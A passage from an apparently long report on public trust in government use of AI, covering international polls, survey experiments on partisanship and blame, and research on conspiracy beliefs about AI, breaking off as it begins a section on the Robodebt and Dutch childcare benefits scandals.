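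Pew found larger gaps when it asked Europeans whether they trusted the EU to regulate AI. Among Germans with a favourable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany (AfD), 43% did, compared with 78% of other Germans. This 35-point gap was the widest that Pew found for any right-wing populist party. The next widest were 21 points for the Sweden Democrats, 20 for Fidesz in Hungary, 19 for Law and Justice in Poland and 17 for Reform UK. The narrowest was 12 points, for the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands.

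The gap was reversed for trust in the United States to regulate AI. Supporters of the AfD, Fidesz, Law and Justice, Reform UK, France's National Rally, Spain's Vox and several similar parties trusted it more than their compatriots did, as did right-wing people in general in 15 countries. In Spain, 45% of people on the right and 21% of people on the left trusted the United States, and in Australia the figures were 53% and 15%.

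These Europeans were mostly judging the government that would do the regulating. Of Poles with a favourable view of the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, twelve days after Pew's pollsters began the survey, and right-wing populists had political reasons to like his government and dislike the EU. Democrats in the United States were also judging the government when more of them trusted the EU than their own country to regulate AI. Right-wing respondents may instead prefer light regulation and think the United States does it better. Pew had not asked these questions before, so nobody can check whether the gap in trust towards the United States was narrower under Biden.

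### A British poll on public services

In November 2025 the pollster Opinium asked 2,050 British adults, on behalf of the research foundation Nesta, to choose between two opinions about AI in the public sector. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports that 41% leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and the public sector should not use it, while 29% thought it could be transformative and should be widely adopted.

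Support for AI in Nesta's poll depended on the service. More people supported than opposed its use in healthcare (38% to 31%), transport (37% to 25%) and education (36% to 30%). More opposed than supported it in policing and criminal justice (38% to 28%), defence (37% to 28%) and social care (34% to 29%). More respondents wanted public consultation before the public sector introduces AI than wanted to leave the decision to experts (52% to 20%). Nesta's two write-ups of the poll give different figures for the share of people who trust the public sector to use AI responsibly (23% and 40%), so neither figure is reliable.

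A 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the British science and technology department, found more positive attitudes, with 72% of adults comfortable with the government using data to uncover patterns and trends. Much government AI does this. Nesta's question used the word "dangerous" and DSIT's did not mention AI, and the gap between the results suggests that neither is a reliable guide to what the public thinks of a real system.

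Nesta also held workshops in which 137 people spent about three and a half hours considering Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Afterwards, 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, although the poll had found more opposition than support in social care. Nesta runs these workshops to build public confidence and sees them as evidence that consultation works. They suggest that much of the British doubt is mistrust rather than distrust. But these participants were studying a note-taking tool, and a system that scores claimants for fraud might lose support the longer people studied it.

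Party loyalty seems to matter less in Britain than in the United States. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports surveys of Britain and Japan from November 2024, when the centre-left Labour Party had governed Britain for four months. Britons further to the right were more supportive of AI in public administration. A pure winner-loser gap would have made those on the left more supportive, so ideology, or attitudes to technology that go with it, outweighed dislike of the party in power. The link with ideology was weaker in Japan.

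### Why countries might differ

The OECD found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. In 2025, most people trusted the national government in only eight of the 33 member countries. These eight included South Korea and Switzerland, the most optimistic about government AI, as well as Norway and Iceland, which are among the most sceptical.

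A rough calculation from the British and Japanese survey suggests that general trust in government explains little of the difference in support for AI between the two countries. Average support for AI doing simple administrative tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.08 in Japan and 2.72 in Britain, a gap of 0.36. The Japanese also trusted their government more, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. In Britain, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.134 points more support, other things being equal, so the difference in trust would account for about 0.07 points, or a fifth of the gap. Pickering and colleagues found that belief in AI's benefits was a much stronger predictor. Although the Japanese were more willing to let AI into public offices, Pew and Ipsos both found them less trusting than the British of their own country as a regulator of AI.

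Scandals may affect national opinion of AI, but countries that had them are not consistently more sceptical. Britain, which had the exam-grading affair of 2020 and the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters on the evidence of faulty accounting software, is among the OECD's sceptical countries. But the Netherlands and Australia had the two best-known welfare scandals, and Pew found that 68% of the Dutch and 65% of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI, well above the median. Norwegians and Icelanders are sceptical though neither country has had such a well-known failure. How a scandal ended may matter, since an inquiry that exposes officials can show citizens that someone is checking, but no survey here tested that.

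The type of welfare state might also be expected to affect attitudes to government AI, but the OECD's list of sceptical countries shows no clear effect. People who claim means-tested benefits have to prove their need repeatedly, so they tend to encounter software as a check on their honesty, while universal benefits require less checking. People in Britain and Ireland, which use means tests more heavily, should therefore worry more than people in the Nordic countries. But Norway and Iceland are on the list along with Britain and Ireland, as is Estonia, which is famous for its digital public services. Other factors may be masking any effect of the welfare state.

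Limits on the press could explain some of the high scores. Journalists in Singapore, the most trusting country in the Ipsos survey, work under much tighter limits than journalists in Norway, and people who never read about a faulty system have less cause to doubt the government. This fits Pippa Norris's argument that trust follows the quality of government only where information flows freely. Press limits can't be the whole explanation, because Germans and the Dutch have a free press and Pew found them nearly as trusting as Indonesians.

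Some people may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. Poushter and colleagues note that in a handful of countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer the question about their own country. Pew counts people who don't answer in its totals, so their silence lowers measured distrust without raising measured trust. A nervous respondent who claims "some" trust to be safe would raise measured trust. But 71% of Indians said they had "a lot" of trust, more than caution requires, so caution probably explains only a small part of India's score.

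None of the five explanations fits all the countries, and these surveys can't distinguish between them, because each covers only a few dozen countries that differ in many other ways. The OECD's evidence about individuals is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of national differences. Age, education, familiarity with AI and opinions about the government predict people's answers, and the mix of these characteristics varies by country.

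### High trust and good oversight

High public trust does not show that a country supervises its government's AI well, because respondents were not assessing their auditors. The OECD asked how agencies "could use AI in the future", so its respondents were making forecasts, and few can have known what any auditor or court had found about a government system. Trust in the regulator also depends partly on whether a voter's party won the last election, which does not improve an audit office's ability to examine software.

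The 68% figure for the Netherlands does not show whether that trust is deserved. A Dutch reader could see it as a fair response to institutions that eventually exposed the wrongful fraud accusations against about 26,000 families, while a sceptic could reply that the same easy trust helped the accusations continue for years.

High trust might even weaken oversight that depends on complaints. Someone who receives a wrong demand for money and assumes the agency is right will pay it, and the ombudsman will never hear of the case. Overseers in such a country would need to inspect more systems at random to catch the same number of faults. But people may be more willing to complain if they expect a fair hearing, so trust in the ombudsman would help even where trust in the software was low. Norway and Iceland come close to this combination, since most people there trust the government and many doubt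 its AI. None of these pollsters asked whether respondents had ever challenged an automated decision, which would be more informative about oversight than another question about trust.

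## Experiments on why people accept or reject AI in government

Polls show that opinions of government AI vary with party, age and income, but they can't show which of these matters, because people who differ in one usually differ in the others too. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to see different versions of the same question or story. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in wording caused the difference.

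### An AI in place of the other party's appointee

*Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a summer 2024 experiment on whether about 2,500 Americans would support letting AI set the base interest rate instead of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party. Respondents were more willing to hand the decision to AI after reading that the other party's president had appointed Powell than after reading that their own party's president had.

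DiGiuseppe and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that in a polarised country AI can look like a decision-maker without a party, so people compare it with the official they would otherwise get. Most would rather have an official from their own side than AI, but support for AI rises if the official comes from the other side. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, appealed to the same idea when he suggested an AI chair for the Fed because it would be "completely neutral", although mindthegap1776, in *The Fed Chair Matters Less Than the Rules They Follow*, doubted that he was serious.

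The paper gives its result as a complier average causal effect, which is the effect on people who see Powell as an opponent after reading one version of the sentence about him and as an ally after reading the other. The sentence doesn't change how other respondents see him, because they skim past it or already have a firm view. To estimate the effect on compliers, researchers divide the difference in support between the two groups by the difference in the share who see Powell as an opponent. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of the other see him that way, and support for AI is 8 points higher in the first group. The wording changed how 40% of people see Powell, and the whole 8-point difference comes from them, so the effect among them is 8 / 0.4, or 20 points. This works only if the wording affects support for AI solely by changing how people see Powell, and if nobody reacts to it in the opposite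 way.

The abstract reports an effect of "over 45%" without giving a unit. If 20% of the people who saw Powell as an ally supported an AI rate-setter, a rise of 45 percentage points would take support to 65%, a rise of 45 percent to 29%, and a rise of 45% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) to about 38%. The unit is most likely the standard deviation, because *Ad Machina*, a conference abstract by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern on the same experiment, reports an increase of 35% of a standard deviation. The smaller figure may be the effect on everyone who read the sentence and the larger one the effect on compliers. Either would be a moderate shift, and neither shows that a majority of any group wanted AI to set interest rates.

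Interest rates are also an unusually easy case for AI, since the decision is a single number and nobody has to explain their circumstances to a machine. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, chose a task closer to ordinary government. They asked people to choose between pairs of human and AI reviewers for welfare applications, whose features varied at random. Respondents generally preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training. When no Black official was available, Black respondents had no clear preference between AI and the other officials. They too seem to have judged AI against the person it would replace, but for them the prospect of an official from another group only made AI about as acceptable as that official, not preferable. Respondents of all races thought AI was more efficient than officials but less able to treat people equitably.

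### The sheriff, the FBI and the same software

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, left the officials in place and changed which of them had the software. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 American adults each read one of eight short scenarios, or vignettes, about AI in policing. The scenarios came from three either-or choices (a 2×2×2 design):

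- The user was either the respondent's local sheriff's office or the FBI.
- The AI either predicted where crime was likely to occur or reviewed police cases for signs of officer misconduct.
- The agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, or the scenario left the subject out.

Every version also contained a warning from researchers and charities about errors and privacy. Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales.

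People trusted the sheriff to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points. With the sheriff, they were also somewhat more willing to pay higher taxes for the tool (0.14 points) and to share their personal data (0.12 points). But average support for the plan was 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Both were slightly below the neutral midpoint, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

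Republicans produced most of the gap in trust. They trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by 0.64 points, and strong Republicans by 0.58, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI, by 0.09. Most American sheriffs are Republicans and Biden was president at the time, so the pattern fits the idea that people trust AI used by their own side. But if party were the whole explanation, strong Democrats should have preferred the FBI by a similar margin. Schiff and colleagues caution that the word "sheriff" carries political associations that "police chief" might not.

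Average support did not depend on whether the AI watched the public or the police. As one would expect, Republicans leaned more towards predicting crime and Democrats towards catching misconduct. More surprisingly, strong Democrats supported both uses more than strong Republicans did, averaging 3.08 against 2.58 for reviewing officers and 2.99 against 2.70 for predicting crime, even though Democrats rated the police about 16 points lower on a 100-point scale. Democrats were then more favourable to AI than Republicans were. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that some Democrats may prefer a biased algorithm to biased officers. If so, those Democrats wanted software to take over a judgement from people they distrusted, much as partisans in the other experiment did with Powell.

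The agency's admission that it couldn't use its tool properly had no detectable effect. For the FBI, it lowered average trust by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so any real drop was probably no more than about half the sheriff's advantage. Sheriffs who made the same admission fared no worse. An auditor would treat the admission as a serious warning, because an agency without the expertise to run a system is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. The wording may have reduced the effect, since the agency added that it hoped to have the resources in future, and some respondents may have given it credit for candour. Even so, overseers who rely on public alarm shouldn't expect much of it over staffing and skills.

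### AI as a replacement and AI as an instrument

The Federal Reserve experiment seems to conflict with the polls. In the experiment, people became more favorable to AI when the other party's appointee held the post, whereas the polls suggest that they do so when their own party gains power. After 2024, Republicans grew more confident in AI and in the government's regulation of it, while Democrats grew less confident in both. In the daily tracking data of *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, after Trump won the election but before he took office.

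Both can be true if people judge government AI by how it changes the power of officials. AI can be a replacement that takes a decision away from an official, or an instrument that lets an official watch more people or check more claims. Under a Democratic president, a Republican might welcome a program that selects tax returns for audit by a fixed, published rule, because it gives the administration's officials less room to pick their targets. The same Republican might oppose software that lets those officials search everybody's bank records.

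| What the AI does | Respondent's own party runs the agency | The other party runs the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces officials | Less appealing | More appealing |
| Serves officials | More appealing | Less appealing |

The evidence for the top row comes mainly from the Federal Reserve experiment. The evidence for the bottom row is weaker. It comes from the polls, which mostly asked about AI or its regulation in general, and from Republicans' preference for the sheriff, but sheriffs differ from the FBI in more than party.

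This reading depends on people's beliefs about who controls a system, which may not last. Someone must choose an AI rate-setter's inflation target, approve its updates and decide when to switch it off. If a political appointee keeps those powers, a suspicious voter could reasonably call the system a political instrument. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. The chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read a short message describing it as biased against their party. A government system that people accept because it seems neutral could similarly lose their support once politicians start calling it partisan.

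The Federal Reserve result may also have another explanation. Respondents who have just learned that the other party appointed Powell may support the AI simply to express dislike of him, and might have been equally happy to let a panel of professors or a fixed formula set the rate. Researchers could check this by offering some respondents one of those alternatives instead of AI. If support rose by the same amount, the original experiment would have measured feelings about Powell rather than views about AI.

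A direct test of the distinction would use a single task, such as choosing which benefit claims to investigate, and randomly vary which party runs the agency and whether the software's choices are final under a published rule (a replacement) or open to change by officials (an instrument). If the distinction is right, the effect of party should reverse between the two kinds of software. If party moved support by 0.35 standard deviations in one direction for replacements and by the same amount in the other direction for instruments, about 260 partisans would give an 80% chance of detecting the reversal. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) has the closest existing design, in which some Americans were told about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. That tests whether people excuse their own side's use of an instrument,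 but it concerns campaigns rather than government agencies, and the AI did not take over anyone's decisions.

Pollsters could ask the same people about software that replaces officials and software that serves them, both before and after a change of government. Supporters of the losing party should become more favorable toward the first and more wary of the second. None of the polls that recorded the swing in opinion after 2024 asked about both.

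### What people learn about a system

AI in government can unsettle people even when political parties aren't mentioned. Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. In some versions officials did the work, as they do now. In others AI did it, and the text described the advantages. The rest described the same advantages of AI but added a paragraph on one of three problems the researchers identified: opaque results, dependency or decisions that are hard to challenge.

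The favourable version raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or 0.36 standard deviations. It also made people feel less in control, raising the average on a seven-point scale of lost control by 0.36 points from 4.14, or 0.25 standard deviations. When the scenario included one of the problems, trust fell below its level in the version with officials, and the average for lost control reached between 5.36 and 5.43, a rise of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI. One of the two statements in the lost-control scale, that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect the respondent's life, closely resembles a question about belief in secret plots, so the scale may partly measure that belief too.

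Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success," in which AI wins support by saving time, its use spreads, and people then discover its costs. Their experiment shows what people say right after reading about those costs, but it can't show whether people will learn of them outside the experiment or stay worried. No version described human officials whose decisions were equally hard to challenge. People would probably be alarmed at being unable to appeal a decision whether AI or an official made it, so some of the reaction may have little to do with AI. For the same reason, the results don't show how much trust a working right of appeal would restore.

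In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read that AI decisions were hard to contest scored 0.90 points lower when rating their agreement that they could effectively challenge the state if it treated them unfairly. People who think a complaint is pointless are less likely to make one, which leaves the ombudsman with less information.

### Who gets the blame

Some legal scholars fear that officials will use AI to avoid blame. A judge can point to a risk score if following it turns out badly, but has to explain a decision to ignore it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would accept this excuse. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation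 officer or both, and either followed or rejected the advice.

In two American samples totalling 2,765 people, Ozer and colleagues found that an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame. Compared with a judge acting alone, blame was higher by 9% of the scale for a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation, and by 6% for one who had rejected its advice to imprison. People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. These effects are small, and a third sample showed no difference, so it is reasonable to conclude that the algorithm hardly mattered. In the third sample, people who thought the judge had let the algorithm decide blamed the judge more for it, which may explain why the advice did not protect judges.

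Judges may expect an algorithm's recommendation to protect them from public blame more than it does. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect the recommendation to reduce the blame they receive for a mistake. If so, the algorithm may be influencing decisions because judges are wrong about how the public assigns blame.

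A judge is easy to blame, though, because the scenario named one decision-maker, one victim and a direct link between them. The experiment doesn't show whom people would hold responsible when software sends out thousands of letters. That case involves what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

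### Opinions and conduct

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a situation. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment in which Yotam Margalit's team instead gave people real paid work. In February 2023 the team recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and offered a $3 task, which most would prefer, and a $1 task. It then told each worker which task they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had made the choice. In fact everyone did the same work, judging the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI, others read mostly gloomy ones, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them whether algorithms should replace people in government decisions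 such as police patrols, parole and food stamps. A total of 1,502 workers completed this survey.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views of government AI, whether it gave them the better job or the worse one. But they were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it than workers who thought a person had chosen it.

Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among workers who had read hopeful comments about AI than among those who had read about fashion. Gloomy comments lowered it by 8 points. Hopeful comments also won over workers who were sceptical at first. The comments barely changed views on using AI to punish individuals, as in parole decisions.

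Republicans and Democrats in this experiment began with similar views, and Margalit described the chance to build a cross-party coalition as "perhaps only a temporary one". The later polls suggest he was right to be cautious. The result also implies that people may not form an opinion about policy from a bad experience with an automated decision unless somebody, such as a journalist or an auditor, connects the two for them. But the workers lost two dollars to a private employer, and someone who loses a month's benefits to the state has a much stronger reason to make that connection.

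Because an algorithm may change what people do without changing their opinions, a vignette that changes opinions may not change behaviour. Respondents who told Schiff and colleagues that they would pay higher taxes for the sheriff's software didn't have to pay anything. Vignettes also get attention that real systems rarely do. Wuttke and colleagues kept each scenario on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and about 99% of respondents could afterwards name the policy area, whereas a benefits claimant may never learn that software was involved.

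Margalit's team came closest to recording complaints. It let workers comment on how they had been assigned, and 36% did, about three-quarters of whom had got the worse job. But none of these researchers counted real votes, or complaints or appeals against a government decision. Ozer and colleagues asked whether people would vote for the judge and found that the algorithm made no difference. A benefits agency could measure appeals by adding a line to its letters telling recipients that software had flagged their case, introducing the line district by district in random order, and counting the appeals and how many succeeded. If appeals rose and the same share succeeded, the notice would be bringing out errors that had gone unreported. If appeals rose but the number that succeeded did not, the notice would only have given the appeals office more work.

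## Research on conspiracy beliefs about AI

Psychologists have begun to ask people directly whether they believe in secret plots involving AI. The statement about "anonymous forces" in Wuttke's experiment only hinted at such plots. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people in the United States and China. It distinguishes conspiracy theories in which powerful people use AI against the public, for instance to track citizens, from those in which AI itself sets out to control humanity.

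One hypothesis is that people believe conspiracy theories about AI more readily when AI seems threatening, because a hidden culprit offers a simple explanation for a frightening change. On this view, AI should attract more suspicion if it can operate without human instructions (autonomy) and less if its interests match those of its users (interdependence).

### Autonomy and whose interests the AI serves

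The first study was a survey of 300 Americans, who rated their agreement with ten statements about AI plots on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.17, which leans towards disagreement. People who saw AI as more autonomous believed the statements more (r = 0.32), and people who thought its interests matched those of humans believed them less (r = −0.19). Belief in the statements had no clear link to how intelligent people thought AI was.

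Belief in conspiracies about AI was also uncorrelated with how transparent people thought AI was (r = 0.00), though with 300 respondents, a weak correlation of up to about 0.11 in either direction can't be ruled out. This result doesn't show whether governments can calm suspicion by explaining their systems, because the survey measured impressions of AI in general, such as whether lay people can easily understand its decisions, and not the effect of any agency's disclosure.

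VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026) reports later research by Zhao, which found that people in areas at higher risk of natural disasters are more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but less so if they are confident that the government can handle a disaster. This suggests that competence may reassure people, but nobody has yet checked whether confidence in a government's handling of AI has the same effect.

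The other three studies were experiments. Participants read about an invented AI, either ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, or ChatBanker, a chatbot in a banking app. They were randomly assigned to read that it did or didn't need users' input, and that it served its users or the company behind it. They then rated five statements about plots involving that AI. The table shows the average belief in each condition, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

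| Experiment | AI needs users' input | AI works without it | AI serves the company | AI serves its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Both features had the expected effect every time, and the differences of 0.5 to 0.9 points are substantial. But every average is below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant still rejected the plot, only less firmly.

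The paper contains two probable misprints. It gives the survey's regression coefficient for autonomy as −0.317, but the confidence interval runs from 0.202 to 0.433 and the simple correlation is positive, so the minus sign must be a mistake. A table pooling all the studies also appears to show that autonomy lowers people's sense of threat (−0.21) and shared interests raise it (0.15). A rough recalculation from each study's averages gives about 0.16 for autonomy and −0.21 for shared interests, so the table's two labels are probably swapped. Neither error affects the main results.

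A more serious problem is that the experiments gave participants grounds for suspicion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their description of the autonomous AI raised the possibility of privacy invasions. Those who read it were told that the app, ShopWise, works without its users' input and puts its developers' interests first. Participants then said how far they agreed that governments or corporations used ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society. Some of the rise in "conspiracy belief" may therefore be a sensible inference from the description, at least about the data collection.

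None of the scenarios involved a government agency. If the results apply to government, fraud-detection software should attract a lot of suspicion, because it looks for reasons to deny payments to the people whose data it uses, or to reclaim money from them. Benefits claimants also can't opt out of it, as users of an app can by deleting it. But the results may apply only in part. In the Federal Reserve experiment, AI seems to have gained support because people thought it was independent of the other party, whereas ShopWise's independence from its own users made people more suspicious. An agency that advertises a system as free from political interference may reassure its opponents while worrying the people the system makes decisions about.

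### Americans and Chinese

In the last experiment, Americans believed in plots involving ShopWise more than Chinese participants did. Zhao and colleagues had also predicted that autonomy would matter more to Americans because they are more concerned about privacy, but its effect did not differ reliably between the countries. Unexpectedly, whose interests the AI served explained about 14% of the variation in belief among Chinese participants but only about 1% among Americans.

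Chinese participants were less worried about privacy, which statistically accounted for at least part of their lower conspiracy belief. But they were also more educated and younger: about 92% had a university degree, compared with 57% of the Americans, and they were almost seven years younger on average. Some Chinese participants may also have hesitated to agree with a statement accusing governments of trying to control society. The comparison is better evidence that autonomy and shared interests matter in both countries than that Americans are more conspiratorial about AI.

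### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

A person's general tendency to believe in conspiracies also predicts their attitude to AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, surveyed 298 American online workers, about two-thirds of them men. They measured attitudes to AI with 12 statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, and conspiracy mentality with a five-item questionnaire that Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) developed for use in several countries. One of its items is that many important things happen that the public never hears about.

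Among people of the same age and gender with otherwise similar personalities, those who scored one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on attitudes to AI, or about 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The average attitude was 3.60, so the model predicts a score of about 3.4 for someone one standard deviation above average in conspiracy mentality, which is still on the favourable side of the midpoint. Adding conspiracy mentality to the model raised the share of variation in attitudes it explained by only four percentage points, to 14%.

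Stein and colleagues think that distrust of the people behind AI explains the link, which is plausible, but their single survey could not test it. They warn that making AI more transparent could backfire, because a conspiracy theorist may take the explanation itself as proof of a plot. They still recommend transparency, and add that objections to AI may be justified. They asked about AI in general, so their survey does not show what conspiracy-minded people think of a tax office's fraud model.

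### What the questionnaires count as a conspiracy theory

One of the ten statements in the American survey is that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly, infringing their privacy rights. A well-informed critic could agree with it, perhaps with reservations about "constantly". Companies track people's behaviour through apps, and police forces use AI to search camera footage. The statement doesn't mention secrecy or a plot, and there is evidence for much of it, so on its own it doesn't describe a conspiracy theory. Another statement, that AI intentionally gathers information to control humanity, comes closer.

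The scale averages the answers, so the score doesn't distinguish a critic from a believer. Suppose a privacy lawyer gives a 6 to three statements that describe documented practices and a 2 to the other seven. The lawyer's score is (3 × 6 + 7 × 2) / 10, or 3.2, almost exactly the sample's average. Someone with no information who answers 3 to everything would score 3, and so appear less conspiratorial than the lawyer.

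Some evidence supports the scale. Half of its statements are accusations against people and half are accusations against AI, and answers to the two halves were strongly correlated (r = 0.78). The correlation should have been weaker if the sample had contained many critics like the lawyer, who accept some accusations against people and reject those against machines. But general anxiety about AI could also produce a strong correlation, and belief rose with worry about AI's threat to society (r = 0.63). Zhao and colleagues did not measure conspiracy mentality, which might have helped settle this, and they recommend that others validate the scale further.

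A second questionnaire has a similar problem. In *Dark Future*, Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025) tested 30 statements on 788 people in Türkiye, recruited online, with an average age of 25. One statement predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence and eventually be able to rule humans, a forecast that some AI researchers share. The average score was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, so by this measure a typical participant would count as somewhat conspiratorial.

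Two further results suggest that this questionnaire partly measures ordinary worry. Scores correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI (0.56 to 0.65, depending on the kind of anxiety) than with general belief in conspiracy theories (0.51). People with graduate education also scored higher than those who had only finished high school (3.75 versus 3.51), whereas conspiracy mentality usually falls with education. The participants were mostly students and young graduates, so the education result may not hold for the whole country.

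The general questionnaire that Stein's team used is less vulnerable, because most of its statements don't mention a specific technology or event. But one of them, that government agencies closely monitor all citizens, has the same problem in a country with extensive surveillance. A better questionnaire on AI would separate documented practices from alleged plots and ask respondents what evidence would change their minds. Until researchers use one, a high score on either AI scale shows worry about AI and may also show belief in a plot.

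### Conspiracy theories, parties and losing power

Research on conspiracy beliefs in general is much older and larger than research on those about AI, and much of it concerns politics. In *American Conspiracy Theories* (2014), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent argue that conspiracy theories are mainly for political losers, who feel threatened and accuse those in power. More than a century of readers' letters to the *New York Times* fit this account, since accusations shifted towards the president's party and its allies when the White House changed hands. The winner-loser gap in polls on trust is a milder version of the same pattern.

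Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed data on 104,253 people, mostly in Europe, in *Conspiracy Mentality and Political Orientation across 26 countries*. They found that supporters of parties outside the government scored higher on conspiracy mentality. The link was 52% stronger in surveys that asked how people had voted at the last election than in those that asked how they would vote. This is consistent with the idea that losing an election makes people more suspicious, but it doesn't prove it, because parties with little chance of winning may attract people who already believe in conspiracies.

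They also found that conspiracy mentality was higher at both political extremes than in the centre, and especially high among supporters of nationalist and authoritarian parties. Supporting a party outside government did not fully explain this. It mattered mostly on the far right, where conspiracy mentality was much higher among people whose party was not in power. Ideology itself had a modest effect, smaller than that of supporting an opposition party or having little education.

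The pattern differed between countries and could change quickly. Conspiracy mentality was higher on the right in France, Germany and Sweden and higher on the left in Spain. In Hungary, it was higher on the right in 2017 and on the left by spring 2018. Imhoff and colleagues suggest that politicians' rhetoric before the 2018 election may explain the shift, though they call this speculative. PsyPost's *The exact political location where conspiracy theories thrive* (2026) describes a newer analysis of 13 European countries, in which conspiracy mentality was highest among people who were left-wing on economics and conservative on culture. A single left-right scale would place many of these people in the middle.

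Researchers disagree about whether American conservatives are more conspiratorial than liberals. Jost, a psychologist at New York University, and his co-authors found that conservatives were more conspiratorial in four studies of 5,049 adults (r = 0.27). But across 18 other surveys between 2012 and 2021, with 31,741 respondents, the average correlation between conspiracy thinking and being a Republican was only 0.03. These surveys used a scale that Uscinski and Parent developed, with statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places."

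Timing explains some of the disagreement. Some of the data in Jost's studies come from 2016, when Donald Trump was campaigning with conspiracy theories and Republicans' scores were unusually high. On the five-point scale in the other surveys, Republicans averaged 3.13 in October 2012, 3.51 in October 2016 and 3.17 in October 2018. Democrats averaged 3.19, 3.19 and 3.17.

These averages also limit the claim that conspiracy theories appeal to political losers. Republicans did not score higher than Democrats in 2012, under Barack Obama, and Democrats did not score higher than Republicans in 2018, under Donald Trump. Losing the White House seems to affect which conspiracy theories Americans believe more than how prone they are to believe them.

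In experiments in 2017 and 2020, researchers asked 6,035 Americans about five invented plots, such as secretly working with banks to lie about the economy, and randomly named either Democratic or Republican politicians as the culprits. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to believe a plot when it accused the other party. This bias did not differ between the parties in half of the comparisons and was stronger among Democrats in the other half. PsyPost's *New study reveals how political bias conditions the impact of conspiracy thinking* reports on research by the political scientist Omer Yair, who found that conspiracy-minded people accept rumours about their rivals but not about their own side.

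### Party and conspiracy beliefs about AI

None of these researchers asked whether losing power makes people more likely to believe in AI plots. The American polls after 2024 don't settle this either, because Democrats who lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI don't necessarily believe in a plot.

The general research suggests that accusations that officials secretly use AI to control citizens should appeal more to supporters of whichever party is out of power, especially the conspiracy-minded ones. The belief that AI itself plans to take over should depend much less on party, because neither party is the culprit. If both beliefs rose or fell together after an election, people would be reacting to AI itself or to a general sense of threat, and the party in power would matter less than the American research implies.

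Anyone could check whether left and right differ by using data that two research teams have put online. Zhao and colleagues asked their American participants to place themselves on a left-right scale, but used the answers only to adjust their other results. Stein's team also recorded political orientation, but left it out of the model that predicted attitudes to AI. Testing the effect of losing power would take new surveys that put the same statements to people before and after a change of government, and that name a government agency instead of a shopping app.

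## Two welfare scandals: Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In early 2017, Australian officials were hiding the illegality of Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme, but anyone who said so then might have sounded like a conspiracy theorist. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of childcare benefit. People in both countries complained early, often with documents that proved their case, but both governments carried on until late 2019.

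### How averaging created false debts

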